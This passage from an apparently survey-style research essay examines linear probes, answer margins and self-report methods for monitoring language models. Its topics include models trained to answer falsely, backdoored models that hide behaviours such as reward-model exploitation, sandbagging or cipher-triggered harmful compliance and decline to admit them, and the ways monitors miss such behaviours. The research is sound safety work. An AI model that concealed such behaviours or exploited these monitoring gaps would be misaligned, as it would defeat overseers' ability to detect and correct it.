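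These measurements compare averages, but how well a probe ranks prompts also depends on how widely the scores vary within each group. This may be part of the missing explanation. A classification request could reduce irrelevant variation along a direction already well aligned, which would improve Llama's probe while its cosines stayed the same. David and Fomin don't report this variation, and they say they don't know why a classification format with meaningless labels makes the activations easier to separate.

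### Evidence from other tasks

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found a similar effect with true and false statements in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*. They trained probes on short conversations that ended with an assistant saying something true or false. The probes worked poorly on longer versions in which small talk followed the statement. Adding a closing phrase that asked the model to consider truth and lies in the conversation greatly improved the transfer. A control phrase that asked it to count letters also helped, but less. Some of the benefit therefore came from giving every text the same ending, and some came from asking about truth.

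Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts about cities, the direction separating true from false statements with the question was almost orthogonal to the direction without it, while differently worded questions produced closely aligned directions. Adding a question also helped probes generalize from arithmetic to facts. A probe trained on equations with two operations did poorly on facts about cities without a question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one.

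But the question didn't make correctness easy to read from the activations when the problems were hard. With "Is the following correct?" in front of equations with three operations, a probe trained and tested on those equations had an AUROC of only 0.59. A question can prompt the model to apply a rule, but a linear probe can read the result only if the model can apply the rule in a single forward pass and represents the result linearly.

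Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, provide more direct evidence on whether prompts add information or rearrange it. They gave six models the same texts or images with different instructions, such as identifying a story's topic or its emotion. They then looked for a single map that would turn the activations under one instruction into those under the other for every input. Adding the same vector to every activation accounted for the largest share of the change. An affine map, which multiplies each activation by a fixed matrix $M$ and then adds a fixed vector $c$, was the simplest that nearly reproduced how the inputs were grouped under the second instruction. When they put the mapped activations back into the model, its answers moved towards those it gave under the second instruction. A nonlinear map did only slightly better.

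This matters because an affine map can't make anything newly readable by a linear probe. If the activation under the second instruction is $Mh + c$, where $h$ is the activation under the first, then a probe on it computes

$$w \cdot (Mh + c) + b = (M^{\top} w) \cdot h + (w \cdot c + b),$$

and the right-hand side is just another linear probe on $h$. Whatever a probe can read after the instruction about emotion, a different probe could have read after the instruction about topic. In the toy example, by contrast, no affine map could turn the two languages $a$ and $b$ into the flag $m$ for misbehaviour.

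The argument depends on how well an affine map fits the change, and the fit is only approximate. A rare but important property could depend on the small part of the change that the map misses. Cheng and Kriegeskorte think that the smaller, more complex components of the change have a disproportionate effect on behaviour. Their tasks also concern emotion, style, scene content and number, which a model may well represent whatever the instruction asks. Their result suggests that rearrangement is the normal effect of a prompt for properties of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of a question concerning the model itself.

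In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) used an older style of experiment and found no reliable benefit from adding a relevant instruction. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, topic and logical entailment on three small models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They compared instructions relevant to each task with instructions for other tasks, lists of random words, and no instruction. Relevant instructions sometimes improved the probes and sometimes made them worse, and random words occasionally improved them. For toxicity and sentiment, adding any prompt made GPT-2's activations less useful.

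This doesn't necessarily conflict with the ladder. None of the three models had been trained to follow instructions, so a request to check for toxicity may have had little effect on how they processed the text. The instructions mostly came before the text, and the probes mostly used averages over many tokens, which removes the advantage of gathering information at the end. The probes were also tested on the same kind of data they were trained on, where aligning different sources can't help much.

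One control experiment by Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy supports the idea that a question has to interact with the text. When they processed the instruction and the text separately and averaged the results, the instructions made almost no difference to the probe. This is expected, because averaging in a fixed instruction shifts every text's representation by the same amount.

### Whether the suffix retrieves a criterion

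The ladder shows that much of the improvement in ranking doesn't depend on naming what the monitor is meant to detect. The weights may still contribute knowledge of maliciousness, because developers train chat models to recognise and refuse harmful requests. If such a model has to sort a message into two classes without being told what they mean, harmfulness is a fairly obvious distinction to use. The A/B suffix may therefore lead the model to apply much the same criterion as the suffix that names it. David and Fomin raise this possibility and say that their experiment can't rule it out.

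They suggest using the same A/B suffix with probes for something unrelated to safety, such as the type of task a user wants done. If the suffix helps those probes just as much, asking for a classification probably makes many properties easier to read. If it helps only with malicious prompts, the model is more likely to be applying a distinction that its training made prominent. Either result would concern a property of the user's text. Experiments that block or swap parts of the computation are needed to find out whether the model must compute something new after the suffix or only move information it had already computed.

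## When a probe knows more than the model's answer

A model's answer can also leave out information that its activations represent. In Tillman and Mossing's SimpleQA test, every kind of probe identified GPT-4o's false answers better than GPT-4o's own Yes or No did. The size of such a gap depends on whether we compare the probe with the words a model writes or with the scores it uses to choose them.

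### Hidden knowledge of facts

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers to a question. If $\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$ to the question $q$, the model's knowledge according to the scoring method $S$ is

$$K(q; S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right],$$

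which is the share of pairs that the method ranks the right way round. The model has hidden knowledge if some method that uses its activations has a significantly higher average $K$ than every method that uses only its output probabilities. $K$ is much like an AUROC for a single question, so a probe can't raise it by recognising which questions are obscure.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and had another language model mark them. They added the correct answer by hand if the tested model hadn't produced it.

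Their internal method was a linear probe on the activations after the question and a candidate answer. Their external methods were the probability that the model would write the candidate, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). To compute P(True), they showed the model the question and the candidate, asked whether the candidate was correct (A) or incorrect (B), and compared the logits of the two letters:

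$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)}}.$$

This rises whenever $z_A - z_B$ rises, so P(True) ranks the candidates exactly as an answer margin would.

The probe had the highest average $K$ for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its $K$ averaged 40% higher than the best external method's, but the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external method, so the models could recognise correct answers that they were unlikely to write. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

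One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012. P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", and higher for "BMW" than for "Volvo". The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so its $K$ was 1, compared with 0.625 for P(True). But a probe's threshold can be badly placed too. The highest score the probe gave was 0.465, so a classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

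The gap looks smaller when measured by final answers. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 21.2% when the model picked its most likely token at each step. Gemma, which had the largest gap in $K$, gained only one percentage point.

They also tried reading the probe after the verification question used for P(True), and found that it performed about as well as without the question. They give no figures for this early experiment, but it is a fairly direct comparison of a standard probe with a prompted one. It suggests that, for these facts, adding the question does little to make correctness more linearly readable.

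### Models trained to answer falsely

In an earlier paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created a gap between activations and answers. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In one task, which asked whether a sentence implied or contradicted another, the answer given for Bob depended only on whether the second sentence contained a negation word such as "not".

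Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes in Alice's contexts and tested them in Bob's. Because the model answers truthfully in Alice's contexts, a probe trained there could learn to detect either the truth or what the model is about to say. In Bob's contexts, probes on middle layers mostly still tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's false answer instead.

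To summarise the results, they calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts a probe recovered:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The ceiling comes from a final-layer probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts, and the floor comes from one trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering 75% of the gap.

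This method appends each possible answer to the prompt and reads the activations on both, so it uses a little extra computation. An ordinary probe at the end of the prompt recovered 68%, which suggests that most of the benefit didn't depend on the added answers.

For some tasks, the model may need to compute the correct answer to work out Bob's. For example, in the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one. But Bob's rule about negation words doesn't depend on the truth, and the best probe still recovered 86% of the gap on that task. The models probably computed the correct answers before fine-tuning, which left much of that computation in place. Consistent with this, recovery was somewhat lower when Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead of making a small adjustment to them (69% compared with 76%, excluding the largest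 model).

Probes may have more trouble finding the truth when the data contains a more conspicuous feature. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used data with features such as political leaning or a character's agreement with an answer. They tested probes trained without labels or on easier questions, and prompting methods that use the answer margin. Most methods followed the more conspicuous feature even when the prompt asked about a different one, and none was reliable.

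### A model that always says yes

Mallen and colleagues had to train their models to answer falsely. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found what looks like an even larger gap between a probe and the model's answers in a model without such training.

Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, received the premises of a logical argument and a candidate conclusion, and had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 candidates were valid. The other half were invalid and differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, which reversed a statement's polarity in 527 of 600 cases. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

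A linear probe on the same model's activations had an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. The arguments used 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. Villuri and colleagues tested the probe on each structure after training it on the other 29, so its success didn't depend on having seen the same structure before.

Much of the model's information about which conclusions are valid is available in its answer margin, even though its answers don't show it. With no training or labels, the margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. If the model must choose between YES and NO, it answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. On this task every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model would answer YES for valid and invalid conclusions alike.

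Villuri and colleagues replaced the threshold of zero with a single fitted number, about 2.93, and again tested it only on structures they hadn't used to fit it. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Moving the threshold can't change the conclusions' ranking by margin, so the information must have been in the margin already. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, but this requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. A monitor for rare misbehaviour that used the median would flag half of all conversations.

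Worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. With four examples, the average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01, and accuracy rose to about 82%. AUROC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. This may help explain why labelled examples didn't improve GPT-4o's answers in Tillman and Mossing's experiment. They measured AUROC, which would miss any improvement that came from moving the threshold.

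The following table compares three sizes of Qwen3. In the forced-choice test, the model can answer only YES or NO.

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Answer margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's advantage, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Margin with fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Forced choice, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
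| Freely written answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

Villuri and colleagues call these measurements a ladder, from the probe to the margin to the answer. At 0.6B, the margin lacks some of the information the probe finds, and the answer lacks all of it. At 8B, the probe's advantage over the margin is barely distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.019). The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's, but this was because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither YES nor NO.

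Villuri and colleagues found that the 0.6B model had the threshold problem before instruction training, while the 4B model did not. The problem in the smaller model therefore did not originate in training to please people, which they had initially thought might separate a model's answers from its internal evidence.

The probe's AUROC of 0.964 also overstates how well the model had checked the logic. A probe on activations for the candidate conclusion alone, without its premises, scored 0.817, presumably because some false conclusions sound odd. The premises mattered most when an edit swapped the roles of two things in a sentence without changing the words. In these cases, the probe scored 0.915 with the right premises and 0.592 with none.

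All these probes read activations after the question about validity, so they are closer to prompted probes than to standard ones. The experiment doesn't test whether the verdict would have been linearly represented without the question.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin to distinguish three regimes. If both rank the cases well, the answer is miscalibrated, and a new threshold can fix it. If only the probe ranks them well, the information is concealed, and recovering it requires access to the activations. If neither does much better than chance, the information is absent, and Villuri and colleagues predict that nothing will recover it.

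Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers are mainly miscalibrated, but there is also a small amount of concealment, which accounts for the probe's advantage of 0.076. The quirky models in Bob's contexts are a clearer case of concealment. On hard questions, their outputs contained little information about the truth, but middle-layer probes recovered much of that information. So concealment can be large when someone trains a model to produce it.

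Some failures don't fit any of the three regimes. When Villuri and colleagues asked for the letters A and B instead of words, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options, meaning it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The margin contained the information, but its sign was reversed, so no new threshold could correct the error.

They built a maze task to check whether their method would find nothing when there was nothing to find. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows moves such as "3 units left" and "2 units up". The model has to say whether a given position is where the ant ends up. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths with the same number of moves, so the position alone gave no clue. A probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500.

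Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which Villuri and colleagues classify as absent. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This advantage of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic task, so their claim that the probe always recovers only a little more than the margin seems too strong.

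Their "absent" category is also broader than its name suggests, because it covers anything that a linear probe on one layer and one token can't read. That includes a nonlinear answer, evidence scattered over several tokens, and an answer the model could work out with more computation. A model that can't follow six moves silently might do so by writing down each position. On the logic task, letting the 0.6B model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy to 90.2%, above the 81% achievable with a new threshold. Villuri and colleagues didn't run this test on the long mazes, so their results don't rule out a fix there.

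### When the wording gives the answer away

Villuri and colleagues began with the more usual design, in which a model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. For a 4B model, a probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.818, while a classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, reached 0.947. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which can be seen from the text alone.

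The result also depended on the labels, which two strong language models produced for that comparison. When Villuri and colleagues instead judged correctness by keywords, the probe scored 0.856 and the text features 0.870. But keyword labels partly measure wording, so anything in the activations that tracks wording will help predict them. Forecasts made before the model answers have a similar weakness, since four simple measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises, beat every probe at that stage.

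Villuri and colleagues conclude that surface features of the answer and poor labels can reproduce published probing results. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), for example, reported that models sometimes encode a correct answer while writing a wrong one. But Villuri and colleagues tested their own logic task and did not rerun the earlier experiments. They showed that similar results can arise without hidden knowledge, which is a good reason to ask for better controls but doesn't show that the earlier findings were wrong.

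On other tasks too, surface features can help identify correct answers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe that chose among four sampled answers picked a correct one for 34 of 39 questions, while a selector that used only features such as length and the presence of a final-answer line did so for 35. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of true and false answers, *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.715 from six surface features, such as the number of negations.

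*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. Its comparison of four detection approaches does not include a text-only classifier. Surface features probably explain some of the result, although their score of 0.715 is well below the probes' lowest AUROC of 0.904.

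Text-only classifiers are not always as accurate as probes. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that identify which capabilities a request needs, using 220 requests with misleading wording. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for three text-only baselines.

### How far the criticism reaches factual recall

A bad threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. If a model is biased towards calling every candidate correct, its P(True) scores all go up, but the order of the candidates stays the same and so does $K$. Gekhman and colleagues also compared the probe with output scores, so Villuri and colleagues' claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the output logits doesn't apply to this experiment.

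P(True) may have understated what those logits contained. The definition of hidden knowledge requires a probe to beat every external method, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, baselines using Llama-3-8B's output logits on trivia questions ranged from 0.54 to 0.79, depending on which tokens they used and how they combined them. P(True) also asked for the letters A and B, the kind of label that reversed some margins in Villuri and colleagues' experiment. It clearly wasn't reversed for Gekhman and colleagues, since it was their best external method, but asking for "Yes" or "No" might have narrowed the gap.

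The argument about surface features applies only in part. All the candidates for a question were attempts at the same short answer, so completeness is unlikely to matter much. But names can contain clues. In the Volvo example, both correct answers contain the word "Volvo" and none of the wrong ones do, so a rule that favours words from the question would also have a $K$ of 1. The same rule could also help with questions about spouses, who often share a surname. The probe could also have learned something about form from its training data, because the correct examples matched the reference answer exactly while the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling. Gekhman and colleagues didn't include a text-only classifier trained on the same pairs, which would show how much surface features matter.

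The probe also had the advantage of being trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while P(True) was given none. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the lack of training for the verification question, though the information is still linearly readable.

Some wrong answers may also be hard for a probe to reject because the model strongly associates them with the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. Gekhman and colleagues' test is fairly demanding here, because the model itself had produced the wrong candidates. On balance, their evidence still favours some hidden factual knowledge, but 40% is an uncertain estimate of how much knowledge is missing from the output scores.

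*Grounding Probes* (2026) provides evidence of a gap between probe and answer that changing the threshold can't fix. It tested whether models could detect unsupported claims in other models' text. Linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.879 on each of four models. When asked directly, a 3B model almost never answered Yes, which resembles the threshold problem in Qwen3-0.6B. But on texts written from structured data, its scores also ranked examples worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.421.

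### Separating the score from the reply

A probe's AUROC and the accuracy of a model's Yes or No replies are on different scales, and comparing them doesn't show whether the replies are wrong because the model lacks the information or because its threshold is bad. A fairer experiment compares the AUROC of the probe with that of the answer margin, which is how strongly the model favours Yes over No. It then compares their accuracies after fitting a threshold for each on the same labelled examples. The generated text should be scored separately, including how often it contains no usable answer.

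*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) had already reported the difference between ranking and calibration in 14 models answering multiple-choice questions. The same difference can appear when a model states its confidence in words. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and the model's stated probability ranked forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe was better calibrated, differing from the actual frequencies by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities.

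Villuri and colleagues show how much a reply can depend on wording. They tested five models with different phrasings, answer labels and option orders. In the 90 combinations with ordinary words as labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from the threshold (Spearman correlation −0.93), while the ranking by margin changed much less. For Qwen3-4B, fitting a new threshold for each combination cut the standard deviation of accuracy from 10.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

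A monitor therefore needs to fit its threshold to the exact question it will use. When Villuri and colleagues applied a threshold from one phrasing to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings had similar average margins, but only 63% to 75% if those averages differed by two standard deviations. The same applies to self-reports about dispositions. A model that has a tendency but always answers "No" when asked about it may still give "Yes" a higher score than a similar model without the tendency.

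## Asking a model about tendencies trained into it

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on examples in which it always takes the riskier of two gambles, then asks it whether it prefers risk or safety. The fine-tuned model answers "risk", while a copy without the fine-tuning answers "safety". Both received the same text, so the difference must come from the weights. Information about the tendency is more likely to be implicit only in the weights here than in other cases, because the question neither states the tendency nor presents a gamble that would trigger it.

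The inference fails if the developer describes the tendency in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. A model instructed to take risks may repeat those instructions, so its answer is not evidence about what the weights contain.

### Describing a tendency that no training example names

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuned models can describe tendencies they learned only from examples, an ability called behavioural self-awareness. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the Betley team's tasks with open-weight models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). Gemma-2-9B learned to choose large uncertain rewards over smaller guaranteed ones, and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B learned to write insecure code. Gemma-2-27B learned to play a game in which it gets the other player to say a secret word, either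 "ring" or "spring", without using the word.

Bozoukov and colleagues then asked the models about themselves, for example whether they write secure or insecure code, or which of ten listed words they want the user to say. Models fine-tuned across all layers described themselves accurately in every response about risk and 82% of those about code. They identified their secret word in 72% of responses when it was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring". The paper doesn't report how the same models answered before fine-tuning, which makes these rates harder to interpret.

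Some of the questions also closely resemble the trained behaviour. A model that has learned to pick risky gambles might answer "risk" to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" by making one more risky choice. This explanation works less well for the word game, because one question asked for a dictionary definition of the secret word, and the model presumably never had to give one while playing.

### How much a single added vector explains

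Bozoukov and colleagues fine-tuned the models with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that leave the original ones unchanged. In the smallest kind, of rank 1, the extra weights for one matrix $W$ are just two vectors, $a$ and $b$. For an input $x$, the output becomes

$$Wx + \alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,b,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The adapter can move the output only along $b$, and the text affects only how far.

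A rank-1 adapter on a single matrix in one layer did nearly as well as fine-tuning across all layers. With the adapter in whichever layer worked best, the rates of accurate self-description were 100% for risk, 85% for code, 66% for "ring" and 56% for "spring".

The researchers then removed the adapter and added one fixed vector to the original model's activations. They tried the main direction in which the adapter had moved the activations, which gave rates between 53% and 100%. They also searched for a vector that made the training examples more likely, and it did at least as well as the rank-1 adapter on every task. The training examples showed the behaviour without describing it, so a vector chosen only to produce the behaviour also produced accurate self-descriptions.

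In one sense, this means the information is linearly represented. It resembles the earlier case in which training adds the same vector $d$ to every activation, so a standard probe on the fine-tuned model's activations cannot use $d$ to tell them apart. Asking the question helps because later layers turn $d$ into a preference for one answer over another.

A constant vector is a less plausible explanation when the tendency has a narrow trigger. The adapter could learn an $a$ for which $a \cdot x$ is large when the trigger is present and close to zero otherwise. It would then barely change the activations on a question without the trigger. Consistent with this, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that models were much worse at describing their own behaviour when it was hidden behind a narrow trigger.

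There also doesn't seem to be one general direction for self-knowledge. Bozoukov and colleagues trained separate copies of the Qwen model on risk and on code, and the cosines between the two tasks' vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. The largest of these exceed the few hundredths typical of two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, though the researchers describe them all as near zero. But when the researchers removed the shared component from the risk vectors, at least 92% of self-descriptions remained accurate. Vectors from one task produced accurate descriptions for the other in only 10% to 22% of responses.

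The vector may therefore just make risk, or insecure code, more prominent in whatever the model writes, including what it writes about itself. Bozoukov and colleagues similarly suggest that the models may adopt "self-aware personas" specific to each context.

### Predicting and explaining its own decisions

Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model was more accurate. They then changed its behaviour with further training, and it still predicted its own behaviour accurately.

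Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this result is consistent with self-simulation, a possibility Binder and colleagues also raise. A model asked what it would do with a prompt could run much the same computation as if it had received that prompt, then report the result. Singh and colleagues don't count this as introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own internal states as well as use them.

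Self-simulation could be good enough for a monitor. The weights contain a rule, and the question makes the model apply it, as in the toy example with the two languages. But the question has to describe a particular situation, which a general question about the model's tendencies doesn't do. A model might correctly simulate its response to a coding request dated 2024, for example, if the monitor thinks to ask about one.

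Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested a tendency that is harder to simulate. They trained models to make choices by weighing several attributes, and set the importance of each attribute at random. For instance, a model choosing between flats might learn to give natural light twice as much importance as quiet. The importance that models said they gave each attribute correlated at about 0.5 with the importance they actually gave it, and training in self-report raised the correlation to about 0.75.

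A model can't infer a random number from the question, and it would be hard to work out numerical weights by simulating a single choice. Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment has strong controls against inferring the answer from the input. They say Plunkett and colleagues concede that the models may be drawing on stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring their decisions as they make them. This matters a lot for claims about introspection but much less here, because stored self-knowledge would also be implicit in the model's weights.

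### When the input already contains the answer

Singh and colleagues re-examined two experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had a model read short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. They gave each description one of two labels, depending on where the model's activations fell along a chosen direction. They then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new ones.

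To see whether this requires access to the activations, Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before any layer processes them. The probes matched or outperformed Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also tested a direction from a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels, so it no longer corresponded to an obvious property of the text. The model then did little better than always guessing the more common label.

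The other experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicts between a fact the model had learned and a false statement in the prompt. Models had to predict the internal strength of each competing belief, choosing from three levels. For the learned fact, Llama-3-70B was 46% accurate and Gemma-3-27B 48%. Linear probes that received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50% and 57% respectively.

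So a model can do well on such tests by classifying the text, as an outside observer could. This is a strong objection to those two experiments, but Singh and colleagues didn't apply their probes to Betley's, Binder's or Plunkett's experiments. Input embeddings probably can't explain Betley's or Plunkett's results, because a probe on the embeddings of one question gives the same score to two models that have the same embeddings but different fine-tuning.

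Self-reports about passing states may also reflect the effects of being asked. When Martorell and Bianchi asked models to rate their own affective states, the ratings mostly tracked activations that the question had changed. In cases where the ratings had a clear positive association with a probe for the same state, the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings when applied to activations after the question, but only 2.0% when applied to activations before it.

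In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) added vectors for particular concepts to the activations of Qwen3-235B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. It sometimes correctly reported one but named the wrong concept, and 74.8% of these wrong guesses were "apple". A model's answer can therefore reflect that its activations are unusual without reflecting which concept was injected, and the model then makes up a concept. Trained tendencies differ from such temporary states, but attempts to make models describe their tendencies run into a similar problem.

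### Adapters that make a fine-tuned model describe itself

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, developed a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They began by fine-tuning thousands of copies of one model, each in a known way. They then trained a single adapter that makes any of the copies describe its own fine-tuning. Let $M$ be the original model, $\Delta_i$ the change to copy $i$, $y_i$ the correct description and $q$ the question. Training looks for the adapter $A$ that minimises

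$$-\sum_i \log P_{M + \Delta_i + A}(y_i \mid q),$$

while $M$ and every $\Delta_i$ stay fixed. The researchers then attach $A$ to a copy that it has never been trained on.

In their main test, Goel and colleagues used 4,760 copies of a model, each trained to bring up a hidden topic, such as the NBA, only if the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the copies and tested it on the other 100 by asking each, without giving the code, what topic it had been trained on. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real topic.

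The adapter scored 4.76 on average, compared with 1.21 for asking the same question without it and 1.38 for guessing from a copy's answers to 20 ordinary questions. It still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random position, which was not in its training data. But it was essentially useless on a second task, where models had been trained on news stories and the adapter had to recover the headline those stories shared.

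*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to more varied behaviours, including backdoors, harmful roles and simple decision rules. It also adds a second training stage that favours accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The main test was AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to admit to them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. With the adapter, one of the guesses was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. The 59% isn't the accuracy of the adapter alone, because the agent could also chat with the model normally.

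Reports produced with the adapter can omit the most important part of a behaviour. One model had learned to exploit biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Its answers disclosed 16 of 52 behaviours with the adapter, compared with only 2 without it. One of the 16 was a behaviour the model had picked up without direct training. But its answers never stated that it was trying to get high scores. In another test, nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The researchers condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses per model. These guesses identified the compliance in 57.8% of runs, but the reports didn't mention the cipher.

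Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter often produces reports of behaviours a model doesn't have, typically ones from the adapter's own training data. For example, when they tested it on two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of responses claimed some form of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models without this behaviour.

Kutsyk and Zieliński measured this problem in a comparison with their own method, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR). SAR trains a new adapter for each model and requires that model's fine-tuning data. It computes a behaviour direction, which is the model's average activation on the fine-tuning prompts minus its average on ordinary prompts. It then trains the adapter to keep activations close to this direction while the model answers general questions about itself. The training also encourages the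 model to describe the behaviour in ordinary English instead of performing it.

They tested both adapters on eight versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven had a hidden behaviour, such as replying in French to a secret token or adding poisonous ingredients to fish recipes, and one was a control. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the target behaviour.

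| Method | Needs | Detection | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Thousands of copies with known changes | 4.76 out of 5 for hidden topics | Not tested here, since every test model had a hidden topic |
| Introspection Adapters | Hundreds of copies with known behaviours | 59% with an agent on AuditBench; 39% of questions in Kutsyk and Zieliński's test | 59% of answers in Kutsyk and Zieliński's test |
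| SAR | The model's own fine-tuning data | 66% of questions | 29% of answers |

The detection and hallucination rates here can't be compared directly, because a question counts as a hit if just one of its five answers is correct. In one of Kutsyk and Zieliński's SAR runs, only 16.6% of answers were correct and in English, yet 53% of questions counted as hits. SAR also had the advantage of the target's own training data, and the results come from the best checkpoint for each model.

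Results differ greatly between behaviours, which the averages don't show. The introspection adapter correctly identified the behaviour on every question for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies, but on none for a model that switches to French entirely. At least 99% of its answers for the second model confidently described the wrong behaviour, so an investigator who doesn't already know the answer can't easily tell the two results apart.

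Asking about specific behaviours may work better than asking for open-ended descriptions. In a smaller experiment, Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions as well, including whether the model had a particular behaviour. Its answers to such questions were over 90% accurate. Varying the question also avoids the problem of every example from one model having the same label.

### Does an adapter reveal knowledge or create access to it?

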